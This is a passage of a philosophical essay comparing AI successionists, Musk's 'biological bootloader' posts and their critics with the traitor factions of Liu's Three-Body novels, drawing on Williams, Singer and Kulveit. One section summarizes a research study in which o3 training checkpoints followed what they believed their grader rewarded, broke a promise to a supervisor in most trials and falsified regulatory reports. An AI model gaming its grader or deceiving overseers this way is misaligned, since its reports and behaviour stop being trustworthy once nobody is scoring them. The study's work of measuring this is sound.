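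The Palladium article describes another group with no counterpart in the novel, "doomer accelerationists". The typical member works at a large AI company, thinks the work will probably kill everyone, and speeds it up anyway. On good days they believe faster progress will teach them how to control AI, and on bad days they can't think of anything better to do. Like the Adventists, they expect human extinction, but they don't want it.

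### Musk and the bootloader

Musk is hard to assign to a faction because he has changed his position, or at least his tone. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this unfortunately looked more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction but no longer said he hoped it was wrong. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, which reproduces both posts, raises the question of whether he has given up. On 4 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

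Many people took this to mean he wanted AI to replace humanity. Torres collects several reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species. Novak reads the post as arguing that saving humanity isn't important. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) more cautiously describes Musk as recasting his old warning while still stressing the risks of AI.

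The post doesn't settle the matter. Arena Magazine explains that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. The bootloader just stops running because its work is done. On this reading, humans could survive but would no longer decide anything important. Marcus and Miller read more into the post than its words require, but they are right that Musk's position has changed, since he now describes an outcome he once hoped to avoid as a success.

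Each of his positions would place him differently among the factions. In 2015 he opposed Page and would not have fit anywhere in the ETO. When he recommends merging with machines, he reasons like a Survivor. The October post, taken alone, puts his view close to Page's. But only a few weeks earlier, according to Wright, he had endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the leading AI companies to slow down.

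## Where the comparison fails as an argument

A critic who compares successionists with the ETO presumably wants to conclude that they are traitors. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The ETO betrayed humanity by helping a stronger power replace it.
2. Successionists are helping a stronger power replace humanity.
3. So successionists are betraying humanity.

The conclusion also needs the premise that anyone who helps a stronger power replace humanity betrays humanity. The ETO also murders people, sabotages science and hides things from its own members, and readers may condemn it for those reasons instead. Because Liu invented the ETO, the novel can't provide evidence for the premise. It can only lead readers to judge an imaginary case, and the critic then has to show that the real case is similar enough for the same judgment to apply.

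The two stated premises are also too broad. The first fits the Adventists but not Ye, who wanted the Trisolarans to reform humanity, or the Redemptionists, who would rather save the Trisolarans on their own planet. The second fits people who build AI better than people who only write about it, because someone who thinks humanity should make way for AI but does nothing to bring that about isn't helping anyone replace us.

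### Inviting aliens and building AI

The Trisolarans have a civilization and a reason to leave home before Ye hears from them, and she has no influence over their values. AI systems don't exist until people build them, and developers try to shape their values. A successionist can therefore argue that Ye invited strangers, whereas we would be shaping our own successors and could refuse to build any that didn't deserve the role.

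Some successionists have given up this defence. According to Vox, they think even aligning AIs with human values is wrong, because the AIs could become our moral superiors. Anyone who believes this trusts, as Ye did, that a more advanced mind will be a better one.

The defence also requires that shaping works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studies reinforcement learning in which the reward is a score from an automated grader. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

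To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that favored one thing, and users or company leaders who favored the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then followed the preferences its documents gave the grader, the model was following the grader more than the people. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and in most cases it identified the right authority.

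They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On trivial questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts between the other authorities.

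The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

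These findings come from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of them. A finished model with safety training might behave better. Still, the late version was fairly honest when it thought honesty would earn a high score, and anyone choosing a successor to humanity would want to know how it behaves when nobody is scoring it, because handing over the world would end the scoring permanently. Højmark and colleagues warn that without oversight, nothing keeps such a model's behaviour in line with what its developers intended. People who build a successor have more influence over it than Ye had over the Trisolarans, but they can't yet be confident about what they have made.

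Building an AI also makes the successionists more responsible than Ye in one respect. If the Trisolarans wipe out humanity, they do so for reasons they had before anyone contacted them, whereas an AI would have got its aims from its makers' training. The successionists have nobody to rescue, either. The Redemptionists pity the Trisolarans because they will die if they stay where they are. An AI that nobody has built is in no danger, so leaving it unbuilt doesn't abandon anyone, though it may mean giving up a great deal of value, as Faggella argues.

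### Secrecy and consent

The ETO hides its plans, and the Adventists hide theirs even from other members. Many successionists argue for their views openly in interviews, essays and online debates. Traitors don't normally publicize their aims, because that gives others a chance to object, pass laws or refuse to work with them.

But people can know about a decision and still have no say in it. That would have been true of everyone on Earth if Ye had announced her message before sending it. A few people may be in a position like Ye's with AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarizes a 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, who looks at Silicon Valley somewhat as an anthropologist would. Sun points out that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could strongly influence decisions that affect all of civilization.

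After Faggella's symposium, a researcher at a major AI company told Sigal Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because AIs had been trained on human writing and so in a sense the human spirit would live on. Samuel also writes in Vox that several of the tech magnates who have embraced successionism want to escape the control of democratic governments, in space colonies or company-built cities. If she is right about them, their openness about their views is little comfort.

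In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats consent as a question of basic legitimacy. Most humans, he writes, want their children to inherit the future. Successionism denies them this, and the main ways to achieve it are force and trickery, which wouldn't make it right. He cites no survey, but the claim about what people want is hard to doubt. One reader replied that AI could take over and still preserve humanity. That might satisfy some parents, but a successionist who accepts human extinction can't use this reply.

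Kulveit also argues that people alive now have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might live later. If so, even a unanimous vote wouldn't justify such a decision. Yet he allows that a much wiser future humanity might want to hand over power. Those people would also be deciding for their descendants, and he doesn't explain why their wisdom would give them a right we lack.

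Critics would do better to accuse successionists of acting without people's consent than of betrayal, but that complaint applies neither to all successionists nor only to them. An accelerationist who expects humans to stay in charge may expose everyone to the same risk of extinction without asking them. A successionist imposes nothing on anyone by only arguing for the idea and being willing to accept a public decision against it.

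### What people owe their species

People can only betray someone they owe loyalty to, and some loyalties aren't worth keeping. A gangster who testifies against his gang betrays it, but most of us are glad when he does. When Page accused Musk of speciesism, he implied that siding with humans because they are human is a prejudice. If he is right, nobody owes humanity that kind of loyalty, and the charge of betrayal fails.

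The philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to the species in *The Human Prejudice*, using a story much like Liu's. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) recounts the story, in which aliens who are cleverer and better than we are conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. Williams suspects that people who value only general properties, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer, would become collaborators, because they could never be sure that their wish to resist wasn't a self-serving prejudice. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to the species, much as an ethnic group might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. If aliens simply attacked us, Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in *Gorgons Visit Earth*, Speaking of Research, 2011).

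According to Grau, the difficult case for Williams is one in which the aliens painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. That case is close to Ye's founding plan, and it shows that loyalty to humanity can be a reason to object even when everybody survives.

Williams thinks nothing is important in an absolute sense, so humans can matter more to us without being the most important beings in the universe. He thinks intelligence and culture, too, are valuable because we value them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace us with something better, because people have to supply the standard for "better".

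Samuel relies on a similar idea when she replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point". A successionist can accept this and answer that conscious AIs would be someone too, and that their lives would be valuable to them. Her argument doesn't show that our point of view should outweigh theirs once they exist. It is stronger before they exist, because billions of people would then be giving up something they value for beings who don't yet value anything. But anyone who argues this way can't rely much on Kulveit's appeal to future humans, who don't exist yet either.

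The philosopher Julian Savulescu disagrees with Williams. He thinks that being human just means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and that such facts have no moral importance by themselves. He expects that we wouldn't much mind discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and he takes this as evidence that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the idea of humanity we care about is an everyday one, much older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human under it.

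This is a good reply, but it concedes something to Sutton, who says there is nothing sacred about human DNA. If genes don't decide who is one of us, an AI might qualify. The silicon neighbours, however, have lived as people all along, with families and jobs. An AI that has learned from our writing has a much weaker claim to be one of us, too weak to support the researcher's belief that the human spirit would live on in it.

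The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work Evans's doctrine draws on, also criticizes Williams. Some philosophers test moral claims by asking what an impartial observer would want. Williams thinks an observer who felt all the world's suffering would find it unbearable, and that anyone guided by such an observer would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answers that an impartial observer would count happiness as well as suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to choose annihilation. If Singer is right, people can reject speciesism without reaching conclusions like Evans's.

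A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, raises a more serious difficulty for Williams. Some group loyalties are admirable and others are appalling, so he needs to explain why loyalty to a species is admirable. He compares it to ethnic loyalty, which has been both. If loyalty to one's own kind needs no justification, AIs could use the same reasoning to side with each other against us.

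The critic may not need to appeal to loyalty. Suppose a being from a third planet had sent Ye's message. It would have owed humanity no loyalty, but it would still have helped an invader threaten billions of people who wanted to go on living. A successionist who helps bring about human extinction is open to the same objection, even if speciesism is a prejudice.

### Despair and relief

Ye, Evans and Raphael all join the Trisolaran side after losing hope in human beings. Kulveit gives almost the opposite explanation for the spread of successionism, that it relieves painful thoughts, so the comparison could lead readers to assume wrongly that successionists are in despair too.

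Kulveit begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. He says most people who work on making AI more powerful know the basic argument that humans would struggle to control much stronger minds. They are building such minds anyway, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Other sources of strain include sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, a wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of expecting progress to be good. Kulveit thinks the discomfort grows as powerful AI gets nearer, and that people close to its builders feel it most.

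People keep combining old ideas in new ways, and the combinations that ease the discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. The ideal combination would let AI workers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism supports all three beliefs with existing ideas: the campaign against speciesism, the picture of AIs as our children and the belief that progress can't be stopped. Kulveit also mentions guilt about what humans have done to animals and the environment, which people can twist into a claim that it is fair for something better to replace us. Evans would agree with that claim. But Kulveit considers successionism less common than other ways of easing the discomfort, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

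Ye loses faith in humanity before she acts, whereas on this account an AI worker is already building the technology before finding a belief that makes it easier to carry on. But the account may not fit many successionists. One reader suggested that most of them never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume that progress is good. Sutton's calm fits either explanation, and Kulveit offers quotations from successionists but no interviews or surveys that could show which is right.

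Another reader objected that where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false. People can explain worry about AI in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret and very important insight. If such explanations were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit almost every belief.

For most of the essay, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, though he says he considers it false and dangerous and argues against it separately. He replied to the reader that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything in ethics and in predictions about the far future, so they may adopt a view for other reasons and find the arguments later. This is a fair ground for suspicion, but it applies to both sides, because people who would rather not die also have a motive to find successionism unconvincing.

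Ye's despair, likewise, explains why she answered the message, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about humanity.
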